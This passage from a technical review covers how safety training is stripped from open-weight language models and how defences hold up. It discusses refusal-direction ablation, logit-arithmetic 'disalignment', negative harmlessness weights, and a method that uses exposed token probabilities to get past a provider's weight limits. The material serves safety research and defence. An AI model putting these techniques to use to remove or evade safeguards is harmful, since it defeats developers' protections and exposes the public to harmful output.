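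$$\mathrm{JTax} = \frac{\mathrm{BaseUtil} - \mathrm{JailUtil}}{\mathrm{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the accuracy of the model before it learned to refuse the questions, and JailUtil is the accuracy of the attacked model on the questions it answers. Suppose the original model solves 80 of 100 problems, while the attacked model answers 90 and gets 54 right. JailUtil is $54/90 = 0.6$, so the tax is $(0.8-0.6)/0.8 = 25\%$, even though the attack succeeded 90% of the time. The formula leaves out unanswered questions, so an attack that gets answers only to the easy ones will look less damaging than it is.

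The loss of accuracy, or tax, varied widely between attacks. An automated attack that keeps rewriting the request eliminated more than 90% of Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on GSM8K, which was originally 93.9%. Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing reduced accuracy very little. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes, so the success rate did not predict the quality of the answers.

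Nikolić and colleagues did not test ablation. Ablation doesn't change the wording of the request, and Arditi and colleagues' edited models kept most of their abilities, so a careful edit should have a tax closer to that of fine-tuning. But Yi-1.5-9B lost 27% of its original maths accuracy after its worst edit, a substantial tax by the same measure.

Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger Llama models lost no less capability than small ones. More recent evidence on prompt-based attacks suggests that more capable models lose less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6.

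Even an edit that preserves all of a model's abilities cannot give it new ones. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) removed refusals from three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and asked the models to introduce a common database vulnerability into safe Python code. Researchers want such examples to train vulnerability detectors, but aligned models often refuse to write them. The table gives average percentages for 20 of the longer programs over three runs.

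| Model | Refused, original | Refused, ablated | Succeeded, original | Succeeded, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.0 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 25.0 |
| 7 billion | 73.3 | 0.0 | 21.7 | 90.0 |
| 14 billion | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |

The smallest model had not refused before ablation, and ablation did not help it. It often copied the safe code and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the program. The middle model had succeeded on about 81% of the programs it didn't refuse before ablation, so ablation mainly exposed an ability it already had.

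Checking the results took human effort even for code. Carleo and colleagues ran three automatic scanners on 630 outputs from the ablated models. At least one scanner flagged 473 of them, but all three agreed on only 71. Two of the researchers had to review the flagged outputs by hand.

An altered model may also answer more security requests without answering them much better. In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 31B and an abliterated version the same 177 requests to repair vulnerable Java code. The table shows how many patches passed each stage of testing.

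| Stage | Original | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|
| Usable patch | 53 | 120 |
| Applied to the code | 44 | 115 |
| Compiled | 16 | 58 |
| Blocked the vulnerability | 3 | 12 |
| Passed every test | 2 | 6 |

Abliteration more than doubled the number of usable patches, but 114 of the abliterated model's 120 failed at a later stage. About 5% of its usable patches passed every test, compared with 4% of the original model's. The gain depended on how Li and colleagues worded the request. When the prompt used security terms or mentioned authorisation, the original model produced few usable patches and no complete repairs. With neutral wording, the original model completed two repairs and the abliterated model completed one. The original model also did slightly better on neutral requests about Python and C or C++.

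Refusal explains even less when models work as agents, using tools over many steps. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) compared four models with less restricted versions on 30 small security tasks. The altered Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 14.0% of runs and the original in 0.7%. The original had not refused anything, and the altered version was also better at ordinary coding, so the two probably differed in more than their safety behaviour. An altered Qwen model did worse than its original. An altered Llama 3.1 8B failed every task, mostly because it could no longer use the tools properly. None of the models completed the hardest tasks, which involved proving that a flaw could be triggered or that a patch had fixed it.

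In November 2026, Zabihi and Pelaseyed (*Abliterated, but Better?*) compared two newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, with abliterated versions published by others. On 78 web-vulnerability tasks, the original DeepSeek model solved 17 and the abliterated one 14, while both GLM versions solved 23. On 120 tasks that required producing an input that crashes a vulnerable program, the original DeepSeek model solved 17 and the abliterated one 19, while the original GLM model solved 22 and the abliterated one 36.

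Only the last difference was statistically significant, and it would have lost significance if one more task had ended in a tie. When outside providers ran their own copies of GLM on the same 120 tasks, the ranking reversed, with the original solving 69 and the altered version 56. These runs used different software and possibly different weights, so they don't refute the first result, but they do show that little of such a gap can safely be attributed to abliteration. Zabihi and Pelaseyed also had a model check excerpts from the 41 runs in which an original failed and its altered version succeeded. It found no refusals, though the excerpts left out much of the text.

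A headline success rate from a good judge is best read as a rough ceiling on how dangerous an altered model is, because it measures how often the model attempts a harmful task, and success also depends on the model's ability. Carleo and colleagues' results suggest that the gap between attempts and successes can be small when a capable model is given a task within its reach. Low success in today's tests of small open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that larger altered models would be safe.

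### What a test of real-world uplift would need

Uplift is how much more people can achieve with a model than without it. None of the experiments above measured this, because none gave people a goal and checked how far an altered model got them. Nikolić and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether someone could have found the same information through an internet search. They recommend that developers give researchers access to unaligned versions of their models, so that researchers can compare a poor answer from a jailbroken model with the best the model could have done.

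A convincing test would randomly assign people to work with the altered model, the original model or only ordinary sources such as web search. For open-weight models, another group should have the base model and a good prompt, since an attacker can already get both. Graders should score a result they can verify, such as a working attack on an isolated computer, instead of how dangerous a transcript looks. In biology or chemistry, the task would have to be a harmless substitute, and experts would need to judge how well success at it predicts success at the dangerous task.

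The versions compared would need identical prompts, compression and software, given the faults in the forecasting experiment. Researchers should also include ordinary tasks as a control, because without them David and Gervais would have mistaken a general difference in skill for an effect of alignment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 20% to 30% at the usual significance level, they would need about 290 people in each group.

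## Defences and how well newer models resist

Filters and monitoring do not protect a model that anyone can download, so developers have to build any defence against the removal of safety training into the weights before release. Most of the defences below target directional ablation. Some change how the model words its refusals, some train it to refuse even when the refusal direction is removed, and some shrink the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests, which an attacker measures to find that direction.

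### Longer refusals

Chat models tend to refuse with a short stock phrase. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this habit concentrates refusal in a signal that is easy to find and delete. They used GPT-4o to write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests, each of which gives a neutral overview of the subject, declines, and explains why helping would be wrong. They then fine-tuned three small chat models on these refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary instruction-answer pairs.

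They then computed a new refusal direction for each original and retrained model and removed it from the weights. From the candidate directions, they chose the one that reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. The table shows the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each model refused and its accuracy on MMLU, before and after ablation.

| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, retrained | MMLU, original | MMLU, retrained |
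|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100 → 20.7 | 100 → 92.7 | 47.5 → 46.8 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100 → 90.9 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100 → 96.7 | 60.9 → 59.6 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

The defence alone lowers MMLU accuracy by about one point. When an attacker applies ablation, two of the retrained models lose roughly five more points, and the smallest retrained model becomes much worse at predicting ordinary text. Abu Shairah and colleagues infer that refusal had become entangled with the models' general abilities.

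A simpler explanation may be that the attack measures activations too early. It computes the direction from activations at the end of the request, just before the reply begins. If a model opens every reply with a neutral explanation, those activations may not yet reflect a refusal that comes several sentences later. An attacker who averaged activations from later in the reply might find a direction that works, but Abu Shairah and colleagues tested only the standard difference in means.

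### Refusing without the refusal direction

A developer can also run the attack during training. The software deletes the refusal component from the model's activations on harmful requests, and the training rewards the model for refusing anyway. In outline, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta\big(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t};\, h'\big), \qquad h' = h - Q\,\hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top}h)$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is a refusal and $h'$ stands for the activations after the intervention. $Q$ is randomly 1 or 0, so the component is sometimes missing and sometimes present. To keep the loss low in both cases, the model needs a way to refuse that does not depend on $\hat{r}$.

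Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) called their version ReFAT in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. Training shifts the refusal direction, so they recomputed it every few steps from a new sample of requests. The success rate of ablation fell from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama-3-8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B. MMLU accuracy dropped by at most 0.7 points, though the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that Mistral answered fell by four points. Some automated prompt attacks still worked, often by getting the model to reply in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest this was because the direction reflected the plain English instructions they had computed it from.

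*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which computes the refusal direction once before training, then deletes it at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. Some training examples also start with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, which teaches the model to refuse partway through. Xie and colleagues attacked the retrained models with two directions, the original model's and a newly computed one. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

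| Model | Undefended | DeepRefusal, original direction | DeepRefusal, new direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.4 | 0.0 | 36.9 |

Llama-2 learned to refuse without the old direction, but an attacker who measured again could find another direction that worked more than a third of the time. The near-zero figures for Llama-3 are also less exact than they look, because a second table in the paper gives 3.3% for what appears to be the same setting.

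DeepRefusal reduces a model's usefulness more than ReFAT does. Llama-3-8B's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality out of ten, fell from 6.89 to 5.94, and its GSM8K accuracy fell by three points. The model refused 28.5% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, compared with 20.0% after the same training without ablating the refusal direction. Ablating the direction everywhere during training raised the refusal rate to 49.5%.

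If a model responds to losing one refusal direction by building another, a developer can delete that one too and repeat the process. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, did this for ten rounds. In each round they found the model's current refusal direction, deleted it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse again. Deleting all ten directions from the finished Llama-3-8B raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, they deleted only the newest direction during each round of training, so the model could reuse earlier ones. Deleting all ten from that model raised attack success to 97%.

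The defence had modest side effects. The defended Llama-3-8B answered 92% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, down from 98%, and its average accuracy on six standard tests barely changed. But the ten-direction test repeats the training conditions, so it is weaker evidence of how well the defence would resist an attacker who takes new measurements. The last five directions were also barely active on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds pushed refusal into nonlinear mechanisms that no single direction describes. Such mechanisms would be hard to delete with a projection, but other kinds of edit might work on them.

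### Hiding the difference between requests

The defences so far leave harmful and harmless requests far apart in activation space, so an attacker can always compute a direction between them. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to take away that measurement. For each layer $\ell$, let $p$ be the component of an activation along the difference in means. They define the separability of the two groups as

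$$d_\ell = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[p]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmful}}[p] + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmless}}[p]}$$

Suppose harmful requests average 4.6 and harmless ones 1.0, and each group has a variance of 0.5. The separability is $3.6^2/1$, or about 13. If training moves the averages to 3.0 and 2.6 without changing the spread, the separability falls to 0.16. The groups then overlap almost completely, and deleting the component removes little that distinguishes them. Shrinking the activations uniformly does not lower the ratio, because halving every activation divides both the numerator and the denominator by four.

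Each training step selects the requests that the model currently separates most clearly and makes them less separable. Erasing all information about harmfulness would also reduce separability, but the model could then no longer refuse, so other terms in the loss train it to keep its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. A further term trains it to refuse even after a compliant opening. The model therefore has to represent refusal in a form that projecting out the difference in means does not remove.

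Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks: four kinds of weight edit and one that starts the model's reply with a compliant opening. A classifier scored the harm in the replies from 0 to 1. The overall score, where higher is better, multiplies three numbers: one minus the average harm, the lowest of three behaviour scores (coherence, directness and willingness to answer harmless requests), and the share of MMLU accuracy that the model keeps. The table shows some results for Qwen2.5-7B.

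| Defence | Harm, ordinary ablation | Harm, automated search for an edit | Coherent replies | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 99% | 0.47 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 100% | 0.86 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 98% | 0.61 |
| Booster | 0.43 | 0.77 | 99% | 0.55 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 54% | 0.42 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 99% | 0.29 |

ART is another method that trains models to keep refusing after ablation, and Booster is a defence against harmful fine-tuning. AMRA disguises the refusal signal and repairs the later layers so that they can still use it. AMRA had the lowest harm scores in the table, but nearly half its replies were incoherent, and a harm classifier counts incoherent text as safe.

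ReFAT did far worse here than in its original test. It barely reduced the harm caused by ordinary ablation, and it raised the harm caused by a compliant opening from 0.10 to 0.53. On five of the eight models, it scored worse than no defence. Coalson and Hong also report that ReFAT has no official implementation and that they could not reliably reproduce its published results. Those results may depend on details that others have not managed to replicate.

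INSEP averaged 0.80 over the eight models, compared with 0.47 for undefended models and 0.56 for the next best defence. On Qwen2.5-7B it left MMLU accuracy unchanged and raised refusals of harmless requests from about 5% to 6%. INSEP's developers produced these results and ran the other defences at their published settings. Tuning raised the scores of most methods, in one case by 0.32, but on Qwen2.5-7B every other defence still scored below INSEP's worst-case score after tuning.

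The attacks also computed their directions mostly from prompts that overlap INSEP's training data, but Brugere and colleagues report that the defence held against an attacker with entirely separate prompts. They did not test it against fine-tuning or against a gradient-descent search for a working direction, which Wollschläger and colleagues ran on undefended models. They say INSEP makes attacks that depend on estimating a direction harder to carry out, but does not guarantee protection against every attacker.

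### Why protection may not carry over to other attacks

A model can keep refusing harmful requests after one direction is deleted from its activations, yet stop after a different one is. Suppose it refuses when an activation's component along either of two perpendicular directions, $a$ or $b$, exceeds 3. Harmful requests average 4 along both directions, and harmless ones average 0. Deleting $a$ leaves a component of 4 along $b$, so the model still refuses, and training against the deletion of $a$ appears to have worked. But an attacker who computes a new difference in means gets $(4, 4)$, which points halfway between $a$ and $b$. Removing that one direction from an activation of $(4, 4)$ leaves $(0, 0)$, so the model no longer refuses. Something similar may have happened to Llama-2 under DeepRefusal.

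Some newer edits work without estimating a refusal direction. One method that Young tested in November 2026 adjusts each edited matrix until its outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, while holding the harmless outputs fixed. Defences that disperse or disguise the refusal direction offer no obvious protection against this method. The published tests of extended refusal, ReFAT and DeepRefusal do not include such an edit, and Young recommends that developers of such defences test against one.

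Tamper-resistant training is designed to defend against attackers who fine-tune a model on harmful data. The developer simulates such attacks and adjusts the weights so that further gradient steps recover as little harmful behaviour as possible. This does not necessarily protect the model against ablation, which uses no gradient steps.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested ablation and prefilled openings, neither of which needs gradients, on models with fine-tuning defences. These attacks raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and test set. For Llama-3.1-8B, Young cites success rates of 79% to 98% against fine-tuning defences when the attacker could choose the best of many ablations, compared with 99% with no defence. The paper proposes adding ART to these defences and reports that it lowers the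 success of ablation and prefilling by 10% to 20%. This reduction is useful, but the most successful attacks would still work most of the time.

Xie et al. and Brugere et al. both exclude fine-tuning from their tests, so a model that withstands ablation may still lose its refusals after a few gradient steps on harmful examples.

### Logit arithmetic and public base models

None of these experiments tested logit arithmetic, and there is little reason to expect the defences to stop emulated disalignment. That method starts from the base model's logits and moves them away from the aligned model's. These defences change only the aligned model, so the attacker can still start from an unprotected base model. INSEP also trains the defended model to keep its original answers and refusals. If that training succeeds, the logits that the attacker subtracts will change little.

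Defences that strengthen refusal later in the reply could help the attacker. Suppose the base model has a 0.05 probability of switching to a refusal midway through a harmful answer. If the aligned model has the same probability, emulated disalignment changes nothing at that point. If training has raised the aligned model's probability to 0.8, then with $\alpha = 0.5$ the formula divides the base model's probability of refusing by 4 and multiplies its probability of continuing by about 2.2. After rescaling, the probability of a refusal falls from 0.05 to 0.006. No one has published this experiment on a defended model, and the per-token approximation may work poorly when the two models differ so much.

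A developer could withhold the base model, which emulated disalignment needs. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking would still be possible, because it needs only the released model and two small guide models. The attacker can also offset firmer refusals with a larger $\alpha$. Resistance to ablation would help against mixtures like Pernice and Aranguri's, which need a working ablated copy of the model.

### Whether newer releases resist removal better

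Newer models with ordinary safety training might also be harder to alter. The developer of one removal tool claimed that ordinary ablation increasingly fails on the latest models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer releases. For each model, Young used an automated search to look for the edit that left the fewest refusals without changing the model's first-token predictions too much on harmless prompts. WildGuard, an automatic judge, then counted refusals on 972 harmful requests not used in the search.

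The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. The figures for direction-based removal are averages over three or four methods, and the last column gives results for the edit that fits matrices without estimating a direction.

| Older and newer release | Before editing | After direction-based removal | After the fitted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
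| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |

Only the OLMo pair clearly supports the claim that newer models resist better. Both OLMo models refused about equally often before editing, but the newer one kept far more of its refusals after direction-based edits. In both Qwen pairs, the newer model refused more often to begin with, and its lead was about the same after direction-based edits. The newer Mistral model started well ahead of the older one but lost its entire lead.

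The Gemma result is fragile. One method failed on Gemma-4-31B and left refusals at their original level. Without that method, the newer model refused 1.1 points less than the older one. The increase also came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled, which the newer model refused 49 points more. Its refusals fell by 7 points on the four public test sets.

A larger problem is that Young ran each search on the big models only once. When he repeated the searches on the small Qwen pair with a different random seed, refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14-point difference for the fitted edit disappeared. If the big models vary as much, most differences in the table could be due to chance. Young estimated this variation in two ways, and only the OLMo increase after direction-based removal stood out under both. Its range was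 about 22 to 52 points under the simpler method.

Nobody checked WildGuard's labels by hand, and nobody has validated this judge against human ratings of edited models. WildGuard also comes from the developer of the OLMo models, and the OLMo training data include prompts from WildGuard's dataset. The OLMo increase was 32 points with a second judge, compared with 37 with WildGuard, so the choice of judge probably does not explain the increase.

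Even the OLMo result shows resistance only to a limited search. Other people have published altered copies of some of these models that refused much less often than Young's. A public copy of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7% of the requests, while the lowest rate among Young's edits was 10.8%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 1.4% and 14.0%, so someone who put in more effort could evidently remove nearly all refusals from both models. The public copies' predictions differed more from the originals' than Young's did, but their average scores on five ability tests were within a point of the originals'.

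Young did not test why Olmo-3.1 resisted direction-based edits better. He cites an experiment on a small OLMo-2 model in which more varied refusal openings spread refusal over more dimensions and made deleting a single vector less effective. This resembles the idea behind extended refusal and suggests that the variety of refusals in the training data may matter more than a model's release date.

### Never teaching the capability

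All the defences above protect refusals but leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. Ablation then exposes less, as Carleo and colleagues found with their smallest code model. Filtering before pretraining also protects against attacks that use the base model's logits, which the other defences miss. The base model lacks the material too, and subtracting logits cannot supply facts that neither model has learned.

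In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had filtered out material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such material, far more than models with earlier safeguards added after pretraining, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web.

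The Chinese developer Moonshot applied a form of filtering to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) places it in the class of models with 3 trillion parameters. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which cites Reuters, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and the environments it used for reinforcement learning. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the filtering. Moonshot says the filtered model is still better at such attacks than its predecessor.

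Filtering raised the share of the test that the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but most of the skill remained. Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at programming, which draws on the same understanding of code as finding software flaws. Facts about a pathogen are probably easier to leave out, because fewer ordinary tasks depend on them. The scores do not show how much of the lost skill an attacker could restore by fine-tuning the published weights on hacking data.

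Filtering training data stops a model from learning a skill, so the skill is missing for every user. If the model is instead trained to refuse, its developer can still give trusted users a version that refuses less. Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by letting more organisations check their own software for flaws, but filtering would give those organisations a weaker model too.

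## What an adjustable harmlessness weight permits

A developer who wants to offer several levels of caution can train a separate model for each, or combine the logits of existing models in proportions chosen at inference time. One of these proportions, the harmlessness weight, sets how strongly the harmlessness objective shapes the output. Most people who build such systems want a better balance between safety and usefulness, but the weight can also be negative, which reverses the objective.

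### Combining models trained for different objectives

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start with a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and train one copy of it for each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. By the derivation behind emulated disalignment, a copy trained on reward $R_i$ with penalty $\beta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{R_i/\beta}$. A user who gives the objectives weights $w_i$ wants a model trained on the weighted sum of the rewards. The trained copies already contain what is needed to compute it:

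$$\pi_w \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i R_i\Big) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\sum_i w_i}\,\prod_i \pi_i^{\,w_i}$$

If the weights sum to one, the reference model cancels out, so the software takes a weighted sum of the copies' logits and picks the top-scoring token. Shi and colleagues call this multi-objective decoding. The models must share a vocabulary but can differ in size. Changing the weights requires no retraining.

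One test combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, one of them trained for safety. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the mixture solved 45.1% of coding problems, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone, and its toxicity score fell from 5% to 0.6%. With nearly equal weights, the mixture solved only 22.0% of the coding problems.

Shi and colleagues state the problem for weights that are zero or positive. The algebra also works for negative weights, but they can amplify the models' errors. If each model's log probabilities are wrong by up to 0.1, an average with positive weights is also wrong by at most 0.1, but weights of 5 and −4 can produce an error of 0.9.

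### One aligned model and one number

With a single aligned model, the rule becomes

$$\pi_w \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-w}\,\pi_{\mathrm{align}}^{\,w}$$

Setting $w$ to 1 gives the aligned model and setting it to 0 gives the base model. A negative $w$ gives emulated disalignment with $\alpha = -w$. The table applies the formula to the three-token example used for emulated disalignment.

| Weight $w$ | Refuse | Hedge | Comply |
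|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (aligned model) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 0 (base model) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.79 |

Each step down the table multiplies the odds of complying rather than refusing by the same factor of about 10.6. A weight below zero reverses harmlessness instead of removing it, but the arithmetic is the same, and software that accepts a weight of 0.1 will also accept −0.1 unless someone adds a check.

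Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) reached the same formula from a practical problem in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. Developers have to choose the penalty $\beta$ before training, and finding a good value usually means training several models. They proved that the ideal models for all values of $\beta$ are mixtures of the reference model and any one aligned model. Mixing with weight $w$ imitates a model trained with penalty $\beta/w$, so a developer can try many penalties after a single training run.

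They checked this on a summarisation task, with another model judging summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures performed much like models retrained at the corresponding penalties, even at weights above 1. This is good evidence that the per-token approximation works in the safe direction. It is weaker evidence about negative weights, where $\beta/w$ no longer makes sense as a penalty. The closest check of those is Zhou and colleagues' comparison with direct disalignment, in which the match was poor for the most strongly aligned models.

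Liu and colleagues also asked a 7-billion-parameter chat model, Zephyr, how to make a fake credit card. At a weight of 0 it gave instructions, at 1/6 it added a disclaimer and offered a general overview, and at 1 it refused. At 10 it still refused, but its spelling and spacing broke down, so pushing too far damages the text in the safe direction as well. Running two models doubles the time and memory required. Averaging their parameters takes less of both but works less well.

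*DeRaDiff* (2026) also applies the method to an image generator, SDXL, and compares the results with models retrained at each penalty.

### The test with negative weights

Shi and colleagues tested negative weights themselves. They trained two copies of Alpaca-7B on pairs of responses, one to prefer the more helpful response and the other the safer one. They increased the first model's weight and lowered the second's, keeping the sum at one. Reward models scored the output, and lower harmlessness scores meant more harmful text.

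| Weights (helpful, harmless) | 1, 0 | 2, −1 | 3, −2 | 4, −3 | 5, −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness score | −8.26 | −11.96 | −13.47 | −13.78 | −14.88 |
| Helpfulness score | 7.28 | 7.45 | 8.59 | 8.68 | 7.49 |

More than half of the fall in harmlessness came with the first step. Helpfulness did not fall below its starting value, so the text had probably not turned into gibberish. Averaging the two models' parameters with the same extreme weights produced a single repeated word.

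Shi and colleagues remark that nobody had to train an unsafe model, because a model trained towards a reward has also learned what the opposite behaviour would be. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking, by contrast, works well only with a guide model fine-tuned on harmful answers.

The 6.6-point drop in reward score cannot be converted into a number of harmful answers, because reward scores have no natural unit. The weight on helpfulness also rose from 1 to 5 across the table, which may explain some of the change. The table starts from the helpfulness model, so it does not show that the mixture became more harmful than its base model, Alpaca.

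### What a set of single-objective models adds

The difference between a base model and its aligned version mixes safety with everything else that fine-tuning changed, so subtracting it can make a model less helpful as well as less safe. Separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness let a user reverse harmlessness while keeping helpfulness.

Suppose a base model responds to a harmful request with a refusal, a useful answer or rambling text. Before rescaling, helpfulness training multiplies the probability of a useful answer by 4 and divides that of rambling by 4. Harmlessness training multiplies the probability of a refusal by 8 and divides that of a useful answer by 8.

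| Model | Refusal | Useful harmful answer | Rambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Trained for helpfulness | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Trained for harmlessness | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Trained for both | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Emulated disalignment, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Helpfulness weight 2, harmlessness weight −1 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.001 |

Emulated disalignment contrasts the base model with the model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so it reverses the helpfulness training too and mostly produces rambling. The mixture in the last row almost always gives a useful answer, and it doesn't need the base model. Withholding the base model would block emulated disalignment, but it offers no protection against the mixture once a developer has published a set like this.

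The extra danger is smaller than the last two rows suggest. The model trained only for helpfulness already gives a useful harmful answer 70% of the time in this example, and anyone with the set can run that model alone. Most of the risk comes from publishing a model with no harmlessness training. Shi and colleagues' scores indicate that the contrast adds to that risk, but nobody seems to have measured by how much on current models.

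### Steerable systems in 2026

Recent systems offer similar control through different mechanisms, and the mechanism affects what an extreme setting can do. In *Swiss-Knife*, by Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), one model proposes seven candidate continuations at each step. Three adapters (small sets of extra parameters), one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, score the candidates. An operator can change the objectives' weights in 0.05 milliseconds, and the system had the best balance of the three objectives among the six methods the paper compares.

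The definition requires weights that are zero or positive and sum to one, but someone running the code could remove this restriction. Even then, a negative weight could only change which of the first model's candidates is selected. If each candidate independently has a 2% chance of complying with a harmful request, the chance that at least one complies is 13% with seven candidates and 87% with 100. Being limited to these candidates therefore slows a reversal but does not prevent it.

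*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) uses a single threshold to filter out tokens that a safety score marks as likely to lead to harm. A stricter threshold makes the output safer but interferes more often with responses that would have been safe anyway. At the loosest threshold, a filter like this removes nothing, and the model behaves as it would without it. A user who controls only the threshold can therefore turn the filter off but cannot reverse it to favor harmful tokens.

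Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, put the adjustable part in a small add-on. They trained one add-on on synthetic stories and advice that illustrate Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models, and another on similar documents about careful work with no ethical content. The difference between the two can be an adapter or a set of steering vectors, and an operator can scale it up or down:

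$$W' = W + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

Here $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices and $\Delta W$ is the difference between the two adapters. On Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the model's rate of resisting multi-turn jailbreaks by about 30 percentage points. At the normal strength, it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points and made the model somewhat worse at coding and using tools. The add-on trained only on careful work made the model easier to jailbreak, which is another case of a harmless intervention weakening safety.

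Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that a provider could increase the strength for a user who keeps trying to jailbreak the model and leave it low for everyone else. They designed the method for providers who control how the model runs, so they did not test attackers who can work on the adapter directly.

### Limits that a host can enforce

A provider that runs the model on its own computers decides which harmlessness weights to accept. Refusing negative weights prevents users from reversing the safety alignment, but they can still remove much of it. In the three-token example, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 raises compliance from 2% to 15%. A modest reduction could also help a jailbreak prompt succeed when it would fail alone, as small amounts of steering do. A sensible minimum for the general public is therefore close to 1, with lower settings for people whose identity and purpose the provider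 has checked.

The weight's numerical value is a poor guide to where the limit should be. Karmakar and colleagues prove that, unless the scores are normalised, an objective's influence on the choice depends on its weight times the spread of its scores, so the same weight can have a large effect with one model and a small effect with another. A provider would do better to measure harmful answers at each permitted setting and repeat the measurements when it updates the model.

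Limits on the weight also fail if the provider reveals full token probabilities. Suppose users may choose any weight from 0.5 to 1 and can see the probabilities at both ends. They can then compute

$$\frac{\pi_{0.5}^{\,3}}{\pi_{1}^{\,2}} \;\propto\; \pi_{-0.5}$$

because $3 \times 0.5 - 2 \times 1 = -0.5$. With the numbers from the table, this gives a 79% chance of complying, exactly what the provider meant to forbid. Any two settings determine the whole line. Users would have to sample each token themselves and send the growing reply back, so this also requires an interface that continues partial replies.

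Commercial interfaces return at most a few token probabilities, and Zhou and colleagues left open whether the top five would be enough for emulated disalignment. A partial list omits the tokens the method needs most, those to which the aligned model gives a very low probability. It still sets an upper limit on their probabilities, because no omitted token can be more likely than the last one listed.

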